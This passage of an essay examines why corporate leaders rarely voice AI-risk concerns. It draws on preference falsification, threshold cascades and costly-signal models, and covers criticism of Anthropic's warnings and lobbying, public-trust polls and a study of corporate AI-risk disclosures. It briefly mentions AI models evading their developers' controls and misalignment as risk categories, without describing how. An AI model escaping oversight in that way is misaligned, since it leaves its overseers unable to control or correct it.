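The reputational reward for taking a position grows with the number of people who already take it. People also get satisfaction from being true to themselves, and they lose more of it the further their public position moves from their private one. People with strong convictions therefore hold out longest against pressure. As a movement grows, the reputational reward for joining it rises, and people with weaker and weaker convictions come forward.

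Kuran deliberately omits from his model any benefit to society from speaking. He assumes that each person has so little influence on the outcome that they ignore it. The lawyer assumed the same when advising that one more signature would change little. This assumption is reasonable for each person, but if everyone acts on it, nobody learns what the others think.

Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell, the CIA judged in a study that the Shah's position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran later applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argued that people who hid their dislike of communist rule had misled everyone, "including themselves", about the chances of a successful uprising.

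Kuran's theory fits some executives better than others. Everyone in his model publicly supports one side or the other, so it describes an executive who praises AI on stage and fears it privately, but not one who says nothing. Silence has the same effect only if listeners take it for approval. Kuran also studied populations and regimes, and executives do not face a secret police, so the claim that company boards make worse decisions for the same reason is an inference from his work.

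### How silence sustains itself

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) that most people fear isolation more than being wrong. They watch which opinions are gaining support, then speak up if theirs is one of them and go quiet if it isn't. Their silence makes their opinion look less popular than it is, so more people who share it go quiet.

To test this, Noelle-Neumann asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers were discussing a controversial subject. In August 1972 she compared two groups who both expected socialism to establish itself in the country. Of those who welcomed this, 53 per cent would have liked to join the discussion, against 28 per cent of those who thought it a danger, although the worried group was much larger. But on two other topics, small and losing minorities were at least as willing to talk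 as the majority. She thought a long struggle might reduce a losing side to a "hard core" that no longer minded isolation. People who campaigned on AI risk when almost nobody else did may be like that.

A later meta-analysis, *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) by Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, found a modest effect across 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. People were more willing to express an opinion when they thought it had more support, but the correlation was 0.10, so perceived support accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in willingness to speak. The correlation was largest, at 0.34, when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives. Company heads who sit on the same boards and attend the same conferences may feel similar pressure from one another, but these studies covered political opinions in general and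 were not designed to test executives.

When people in a group hide their views, they can end up in pluralistic ignorance, where many privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do. In the classic example, Prentice and Miller asked Princeton undergraduates in the early 1990s how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), students typically rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were. Those who felt out of step were also less inclined to act on their opinion and more alienated.

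Law and Syropoulos (2026) found in *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* that Americans underestimate how much other people care about future generations. This study wasn't about AI either, but someone who thinks others don't care about the distant future has an obvious reason not to bring up a danger to it.

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner where guests needlessly toned down their concerns about AI for an elected official. Soares urged them to speak their minds, and the boldest suggested that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe everyone out and that this could start in as little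 as three years.

A single story from a campaigner proves little about executives in general. The argument also depends on whether silent leaders are worried. If most of them are not, their silence does not misrepresent their views.

### One hundred people and one missing voice

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a group's behavior can depend on a single person. He gave each member of a group a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He mostly wrote about riots, but the model applies to any choice between two actions whose consequences depend on how many others do the same. This includes speaking publicly about AI risk, because critics can single out one executive more easily than fifty.

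If 100 executives have thresholds running from 0 to 99, one at each number, the one with threshold 0 speaks without waiting for anybody. The executive with threshold 1 speaks once one person has, the one with threshold 2 speaks once two have, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

Now suppose the executive with a threshold of 1 is slightly more cautious and has a threshold of 2. The first executive still speaks, but the other 99 stay silent because each is waiting for at least two people to speak. This happens even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

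Granovetter wrote the general rule as an equation:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by round t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than x. The process stops when F(r) equals r, which happens at 100 per cent in the original group and 1 per cent in the altered one.

Granovetter joked that a newspaper would describe his first crowd as radicals and his second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Near-total silence about AI is therefore equally compatible with 99 executives who would speak in slightly different company and with 99 who have nothing to say.

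Real groups are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, ran simulations in which people occasionally act a little before or after their threshold is met. A little of this randomness often carried the process past a gap that would have stopped it in Granovetter's version. The example also ignores differences in influence. Alfour and Leahy argue that junior people take their cue from leaders, funders and early employees, so the head of a large company who speaks may influence more people than an ordinary person could.

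### Joint statements and conditional pledges

In the altered group, two executives have a threshold of 2. If both sign a joint statement with the executive who was willing to speak alone, each has the two companions they need, and neither has to be the second to speak. Three names are then public, which is enough for the executive with a threshold of 3, and the rest follow.

Conditional pledges can do even more. An organiser privately asks each executive how many others would have to sign, and publishes nothing until enough have agreed. In the altered group, everyone's condition is met if all 100 sign, because even the most cautious needs only 99 others. The method also works for a group with no first speaker. Macy and Evtushenko describe one in which every member has a threshold of 1, so all are keen to act but would wait forever for someone else to begin. Pledges would show them at once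 that they could all go ahead.

The organiser must keep the names secret until then, or the first to pledge will be as exposed as if they had spoken alone. Vague statements attract more signatures, so organisers also have a reason to keep the text as vague as the extinction statement of May 2023. A pledge will not bring in people who disagree.

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. An employer would find it far harder to punish a thousand signatories than one. It is unknown whether many signatories had been waiting for colleagues to go first.

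The events of September 2026 look like a cascade among company heads. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday. But the company heads may have been reacting to the same alarming news, since an Anthropic researcher had resigned days earlier with a dire warning about AI, according to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Altman and Musk had also warned about AI for years, so neither needed many others to speak first. If it was a cascade, it didn't carry the whole industry, since four days later ABC News ran the headline *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

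Amodei's offer to slow down if the rest of the industry does is also a conditional pledge, but it is a pledge to act. It therefore carries an antitrust risk that a joint statement only about the danger would largely avoid.

### Soares's case for courage

Soares wrote his post mainly for people who already fear AI and work on policy. He thinks many of them talk about respectable dangers, such as terrorists using AI, when their real fear is that superintelligence will kill everyone. Listeners notice when speakers seem ashamed of a belief, and they treat it as shameful too. If the proposed remedy is far too small for the stated danger, they suspect another motive.

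Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but a friend who helped write the bill concluded from the veto that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares pointed to politicians such as JD Vance, who said that regulation would entrench the established technology companies. He took this to mean that they had never understood the bill as a response to a threat of extinction. He conceded that he and his friend had each read the same evidence as support for what they already thought.

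Commenters on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* challenged Soares on this. One argued that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and that the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the existing bill would have been unlikely to change sides. Soares replied that he had wanted a bill openly aimed at preventing extinction, not the existing bill with harsher terms. He recalled expecting such a bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight.

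Soares's more direct evidence was the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. They showed it to about seven national security professionals before publication. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements, but noted that success in 2025 did not prove the same approach would have worked in 2023.

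The sample is small, and the authors chose whom to ask. Soares also reports that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that members of Congress who praised the book in private would not endorse it publicly. A commenter suggested that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If so, speaking courageously may have worked because listeners had already changed their minds.

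An executive can take Soares's advice without sharing his near-certainty, because the advice concerns what people say more than how confident they sound. A commenter who rejects the claim in the book's title made the same point. Someone who believes only that the threat is real and that society should do more about it can say exactly that, without apology.

### Whether warnings backfire

Talk of how powerful AI could become may make people want to build it. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by getting many people interested in it, and that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Fear of falling behind may have a similar effect on governments. Soares quotes an interviewer asking Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might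 not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought this showed Vance was committed to the race, while Soares was glad that Vance was discussing the real problem.

These anecdotes don't show how large the effect is. It was probably larger when few people took AGI seriously. In 2026, governments and investors hardly need a chief executive to tell them that AI might be powerful. The effect also depends on what a leader recommends. A warning that ends with a call to win the race gives rivals more reason to hurry than one that asks everybody to slow down.

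Another worry is that people will tire of hearing about catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A leader who wants attention would do better to talk about jobs. But if that leader's real worry is losing control of AI, talking about jobs instead is the kind of substitution that Soares complains about.

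Talk of catastrophe does not seem to make people worry less about other problems. According to Neuroscience News, political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination, or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines did not reduce concern about present harms, and participants worried more about those harms than about future catastrophe. But reading a few headlines in one sitting is a poor test of the fatigue that would come from hearing the same warning for years.

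Warnings might also turn AI risk into a party issue, leading half the country to dismiss it on principle. But public concern does not seem to be limited to one kind of person. In a study of Americans' worries about AI, Clearer Thinking found that demographics explained only 8 per cent of the variation in how concerned people were. Only being a woman and being spiritual noticeably predicted concern, and both effects were very modest.

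Opinion can divide quickly once politicians take sides, and the Trump administration's attacks on Amodei show that some already have. If everyone else stays silent, only the people already fighting over the subject will discuss it. A joint statement by business leaders with different politics would be harder to dismiss as one party's cause, though it could still become partisan.

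## The charge that warnings are self-serving, and how the public judges them

Some critics of the AI industry believe that its warnings are a sales tactic. Even plainly stated warnings do little good if listeners think the speaker is selling something.

### How a warning could pay

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of disputing the findings, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies have found a new method: talking about possible future dangers, which draws politicians' attention away from the harms the companies' products already do. Kayser-Bril, who heads the journalism team at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates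 automated decision-making, adds that even the nuclear industry never tried this.

In Kayser-Bril's account, the method took hold in spring 2023. Politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened companies' profits. Talk of extinction made these problems look small and let companies argue that only the makers of such powerful systems could control them. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that the industry had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril thinks executives probably saw that the story worked and pushed ahead, and he doubts that they planned it in a secret meeting.

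He also cites an open letter of March 2023 that called for a moratorium on new language models. Musk signed it and founded xAI the same year. The criticism of Musk is fair, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis never signed the letter, so they broke no promise by continuing to develop models.

Other critics argue that warnings help companies attract money, because telling investors that a product might end civilisation also implies that it is extraordinary. Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had urged slower development, with caveats. The company cited internal data suggesting that AI was close to improving itself without human help. It was preparing to sell shares, and the same data would interest anyone hoping to profit from such a system.

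Rules can also help a large company. A trillion-dollar company would barely notice a licence fee of $10 million a year, but the fee could put a startup out of business. When David Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025, he accused it of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to its own advantage. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, answered that Anthropic was "one of the good guys". A reader of Obsolete quoted a similar argument about OpenAI, which had said that models above a certain threshold should not be open for anyone to use and modify. According to that argument, so few companies had the resources to build such models that OpenAI could in effect set the threshold itself.

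### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques, premise by premise, the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One premise is that such talk increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and people then began to worry about where such rapid development would lead. Even if the talk did bring in money, a critic would still have to show that the money drew attention away from present harms. The paper gives more weight to the concern about executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves, which could well be a distraction.

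In the Zurich experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not make readers less concerned about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts this as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but notes that it does not settle whether such warnings affect funding or regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's complaint is about regulators. He shows that officials began to mention extinction in speeches and that the Commission later pushed to weaken the AI Act, but not that one caused the other. The EU did adopt the Act in 2024, with rules for AI used in hiring, credit and policing.

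Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, makes a narrower criticism in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as chatbots' ordinary errors. Criminals have already used Claude in fraud schemes. Khlaaf also accuses Anthropic of marketing a "veneer of safety", but her point about priorities would hold even if the company's fears were sincere.

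### What other technology bosses say

Obsolete argued in late 2024 that if talk of extinction were good for technology companies, their heads should be eager to join in. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time, but Musk was the only current head of a very large one to say explicitly that AI might end humanity. Nadella, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Huang all played the risk down. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg even invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to try to quieten him, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

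This reply works well against the claim that the whole industry is conspiring. It is weaker against the same charge aimed at frontier developers that sell access to their own models, because a warning can hurt the industry and still help the company that issues it. Nvidia sells chips to all the competing developers, and Meta was giving its models away for others to build on, so both could lose from rules that helped OpenAI.

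But OpenAI has also opposed regulation, joining Google and Meta in 2024 against SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. Someone who believes the warnings are self-serving can answer that companies only want rules they have written themselves.

The founders' early remarks are harder to explain as marketing. Altman wrote about the threat to humanity in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding. That June, while he was helping to set it up, he said AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. OpenAI had no product to advertise, though such remarks might have attracted recruits and donors. An unnamed employee at one of the leading companies, who had discussed the founders' concern in private with "basically everyone relevant", later told Obsolete that it was usually genuine. This is only one person's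 account, and a company with something to sell can still benefit from its founders' sincere beliefs.

### Costly signals

Outsiders can't see what a leader believes, but they can ask whether an insincere leader would have said the same thing. A costly signal is a statement or act that people believe because someone who did not mean it would lose a lot by saying or doing it. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973, when he argued that employers could learn something about a worker from a degree even if the course taught nothing, as long as able people found the degree easier to get.

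Suppose a leader gains B from being believed. Making the statement costs a sincere leader c₁ and an insincere leader c₂. The statement separates the two when

c₁ < B < c₂

Only the sincere leader then finds the statement worth making. If both leaders would lose less than B by making it, both will make it and listeners will learn nothing from it.

To show sincerity, a statement must require a greater sacrifice from an insincere leader than from a sincere one, so a large sacrifice alone is not enough. Delaying a profitable model for six months loses a company the same sales whether or not its leader is sincere. But a leader who believes the model is dangerous also expects the delay to avoid a disaster, so they see themselves as losing less overall.

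Most real statements fall somewhere in between, because some insincere leaders would make them too. A listener can then adjust by Bayes' rule:

odds of sincerity after = odds before × P(statement | sincere) / P(statement | insincere)

If a listener thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, how much a warning should change that view depends on how often each kind of leader would give it. If 90 per cent of sincere leaders and 60 per cent of insincere ones would sign a vague statement about extinction, a signature raises the odds of sincerity only to 3 to 2. If half of sincere leaders but only a tenth of insincere ones would make an expensive pledge, the pledge raises the odds from even to 5 to 1. These percentages are invented, and critics and defenders of the AI companies disagree mostly about what the real ones are.

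The extinction statement of May 2023 was weak evidence of sincerity because it was vague and signing it required little sacrifice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seemed to demand more. It set out when the company would slow development or strengthen safeguards, and it included promises to pause whatever rivals did. Anthropic dropped those unilateral promises in February 2026. A promise that a company can withdraw once it becomes a burden never required much sacrifice, so listeners have reason to discount the next one. Amodei's September offer to slow down if the rest of the industry does also commits Anthropic to nothing until rivals agree. Letting in outside evaluators whatever rivals do is better evidence of sincerity, since a company with something to hide would rather keep them out.

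Anthropic's most expensive act was refusing to drop its limits on military use, which lost it federal business. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for some of its principles. But the dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it is weaker evidence that the company's leaders believe their warnings of extinction. They also may not have expected the government to respond so harshly, in which case the amount they lost is a poor measure of what they were willing to lose.

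### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

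Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. The judge would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not ask the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available, and said it made him "viscerally angry".

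Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both would make outside evaluators assess frontier models and would override state laws on frontier AI such as California's SB 53. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and be paid by the companies they assessed, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim thought the draft was better than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment, and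 AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic at first defended the draft bill. A spokesperson called its proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days the company "found itself on the defensive", in the words of Gold's *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026). It then told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

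On 7 December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language and that his staff had gone further than intended, producing a complete document he had not read. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he called the wording on state laws too broad but said Anthropic's position had not changed. He also promised to join the lobbying himself. If his account is right, the draft is weak evidence of his own beliefs, but it raises the question of how closely he supervises what his company asks of Congress in his name.

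The draft is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about itself could readily have proposed it. It is also more revealing than a speech, since Anthropic did not write it for the public. Yet it does not fit well with the idea that warnings are meant to keep rivals out, because safety advocates complained that the rules were too light, and light rules would not exclude competitors. Anthropic seems instead to have been protecting itself from the government. Hashim attributes this to the Trump administration's attacks on the company, and a sincerely worried developer in that position might have written something similar.

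### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The same nonprofit organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023. The new statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

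According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers gave three reasons: Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning about it, had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) fairly called the signatories a "rare coalition". Nate Soares and Connor Leahy signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The signatories also include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. A few have business interests of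 their own, though it is harder to see what the mathematicians would gain. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI.

Kayser-Bril thinks the talk of extinction is based more on films than on facts. Many signatories of the November statement, by contrast, think the danger is real and object that Anthropic is helping to create it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which describes a company that is sincere but dangerous.

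The statement says Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but it singles out Anthropic because no other developer presents itself as a safety company in the same way. A laboratory that had never mentioned catastrophe would have escaped this criticism, which gives a cautious executive another reason to keep quiet. Amodei had set the standard himself when he wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the company's principles included "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". The share sale raised more than $81 billion, the largest ever, and the criticism did not visibly hurt it, but the criticism came only a day before the sale.

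Anthropic had answered a similar accusation before the sale, when a departing researcher said it was "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which its critics say it weakened. On lobbying, Amodei's December account listed several years of work on AI rules, including support for tighter laws in several states.

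Neither answer addresses the main accusation, that Anthropic is racing to build something it considers dangerous. Anthropic's older answer, as Hashim summarizes it, is that a leading developer gains access to policymakers in Washington and can use it to argue for adequate policy. The leaked draft was especially damaging because it showed one thing Anthropic had asked for once it had that access.

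### Whom the public trusts

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, asked American adults how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. 27 per cent answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among people aged 18 to 29, the figure fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and 41 per cent had no trust at all. Republicans were the most trusting political group, at 35 per cent, but their trust had fallen the most.

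In the same survey, 39 per cent said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier and close to the 40 per cent of 2023. Another 52 per cent said it does equal amounts of harm and good, and 9 per cent said it does more good. Semafor, reporting the results in July, wrote that other surveys had found the same change in opinion.

Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of companies, surveyed 1,000 American adults from 20 to 27 April 2026 for its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026). Seventy per cent expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, up from 58 per cent in autumn 2025. Just Capital put the same question to 102 institutional investors and 105 corporate leaders, and 76 per cent of the investors and 90 per cent of the leaders agreed.

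The two surveys asked different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Gallup asked what AI does now and recorded "equal amounts" as an answer, which half the sample chose. Just Capital asked for a forecast, and people can dislike what AI is doing today but expect it to turn out well. Just Capital also found that safety and security was the top AI concern of the public, investors and corporate leaders in all three rounds of its survey since autumn 2025. In addition, 72 per cent of the public thought AI benefits shareholders, while 32 per cent thought it benefits workers. Many people who are hopeful about AI may still suspect the motives of companies that sell it.

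The public may trust people who warn about AI more or less than it trusts businesses in general. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette poll for the Future of Life Institute, reports whom 2,000 American adults trusted most "for guidance on AI safety". The poll was conducted online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. AI researchers at universities and international bodies ranked highest, and people also named AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, the figure was 30 per cent, so some of those most likely to agree with a warning are also among the hardest to reach, whoever delivers it.

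Company executives did better with people who knew less about AI. The pollsters tested respondents on what AI can already do, and the lowest-scoring 15 per cent trusted AI companies' executives and engineers as much as university or nonprofit researchers. They were also the only group to put technology companies first when asked who should decide whether and how to develop expert-level AI. In the whole sample, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations.

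The institute campaigns on AI risk, and before asking those questions the pollsters described expert-level AI as a controversial technology with many benefits and significant risks. That description may have affected the answers about development, but it would not obviously lead respondents to favour professors over executives. The survey is also more than a year old and predates both Amodei's call for a slower pace and the leaked bill.

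None of these polls measured how people judge an actual warning. Someone who distrusts AI companies might dismiss a warning from one as hype, or might find it unusually credible because companies rarely criticize their own products.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could show which reaction is more common by giving different people the same warning from different speakers. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss used this method in 1951, when they gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They told some students that an article on atomic submarines came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and told others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) credits Hovland and Weiss with laying the groundwork for research on whether people believe a source. They also studied the "sleeper effect", in which a message from an untrustworthy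 source becomes more credible with time because people forget where they heard it.

A short search found no experiment of this kind on AI warnings, though one may exist. The closest study is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Each author wrote a different text, so a difference in reactions could come from either the argument or the author's name.

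Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about Soares's book. Among the 89 attendees who answered both before and after, the median estimate afterwards was a 70 per cent chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among self-described experts 20 per cent lowered it and none raised it. People who choose to attend such an event are probably open to persuasion, one of the researchers wrote the book, and the study did not compare the event with one by another speaker. Still, it suggests that people new to the subject are easier to persuade, and in Bryson Gillette's survey such people were also the most willing to trust executives.

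In the missing experiment, researchers would show a representative sample one short warning about losing control of AI. They would randomly assign each participant to read that it came from the head of a frontier developer, the head of a retailer, a university researcher or an engineer who had just resigned from an AI company. Half of each group would also read that the speaker had given up something valuable, such as a large bonus, to act on the warning. Researchers would then ask how likely the danger seemed, how sincere the speaker seemed, how powerful the company's products must be and whether participants would buy its shares. They would repeat the questions a month later to look for a sleeper effect.

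The experiment would need about 6,300 readers, or nearly 1,600 for each of the four speakers, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two speakers when about half the readers believe the warning. If the developer's warning made its shares more attractive but convinced fewer readers of the danger than the professor's did, the critics would have direct evidence that such warnings work as advertising. If the sacrifice made the developer as credible as the professor, leaders who want to be believed would know that a similar sacrifice could help.

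## Whether silent executives are privately worried

Most leaders of large companies have not publicly warned about AI risk. Their private views are hard to discover, so researchers have started by studying what the companies publish.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of AI risk. The researchers, from MIT FutureTech, took the 100 most valuable companies as of 15 December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report for every company and any sustainability reports, AI policies or statements of principle they could find. They also emailed the companies to ask what the search had missed, and 16 replied.

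A language model labelled passages that mentioned any of 24 AI risks, and a human reviewer then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. Companies did not have to describe a response to a risk to be counted as acknowledging it, yet 32 of the 100 largest acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the researchers estimated the share at 62 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 54 to 70).

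Companies wrote mostly about harms AI already causes. Among the largest 100, 41 per cent acknowledged discrimination, 29 per cent fraud and 26 per cent loss of privacy. Only 3 per cent acknowledged inequality and unemployment, and 2 per cent acknowledged misalignment, in which AI acts against the goals of the people who build or use it. None acknowledged that AI might concentrate power among those who control it.

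Mass-casualty misuse seems to get more attention, at 35 per cent, but the category combines weapons with cyberattacks, so a bank that mentions AI-written malware counts the same as one that fears an engineered pandemic. The figure for unemployment may be a little low, because damage to creative work, which 25 per cent acknowledged, has its own category.

Thirteen of the top 100 companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, develop general-purpose AI. They acknowledged about eight risks each, compared with about three across the top 100, but they too concentrated on familiar harms. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, while two acknowledged misalignment.

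Saeri and colleagues compared the risks that companies acknowledged with the estimates of 272 experts on AI risk, who had judged how likely each risk was to do severe or catastrophic harm by 2030. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that the experts thought most severe. The rank correlation was -0.16, but its confidence interval, from -0.54 to 0.28, is too wide to rule out a modest relationship in either direction. Companies did mention a risk more often if experts thought their industry was vulnerable to it, so they seem to pay some attention to their own exposure. They may also disagree with the experts, who gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if business carried on as usual.

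The study omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they had no publicly traded shares when the researchers drew the sample. It also omits most speeches and interviews, as well as model cards, the documents in which developers describe particular models and report tests of them. Warren Buffett told Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders in 2024 that AI, like nuclear weapons, was a genie partly out of the bottle, but the researchers found no acknowledgment of AI risk in the company's documents.

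Disclosure is an imperfect sign of what executives believe, because lawyers can list risks that nobody at the company worries about, and executives can have worries that appear in no document. Seventy-one of the top 100 companies reported doing something to reduce AI risk, but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported taking steps without acknowledging any risk.

Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* describes a similar silence about what companies are doing. In August 2026 the nonprofit checked 1,002 of the largest American companies, this time including OpenAI and Anthropic, for disclosures on nine subjects, such as board oversight, data protection and AI's effect on jobs. It found no disclosures on any of them from 498 companies. Board oversight was the most common subject, disclosed by 26 per cent of companies, and 119 companies disclosed only that. Only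 10 per cent had published a policy that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation, and 14 per cent had one that mentioned human oversight. Only Salesforce covered all nine subjects, which a company could do without mentioning catastrophe.

### What companies tell investors

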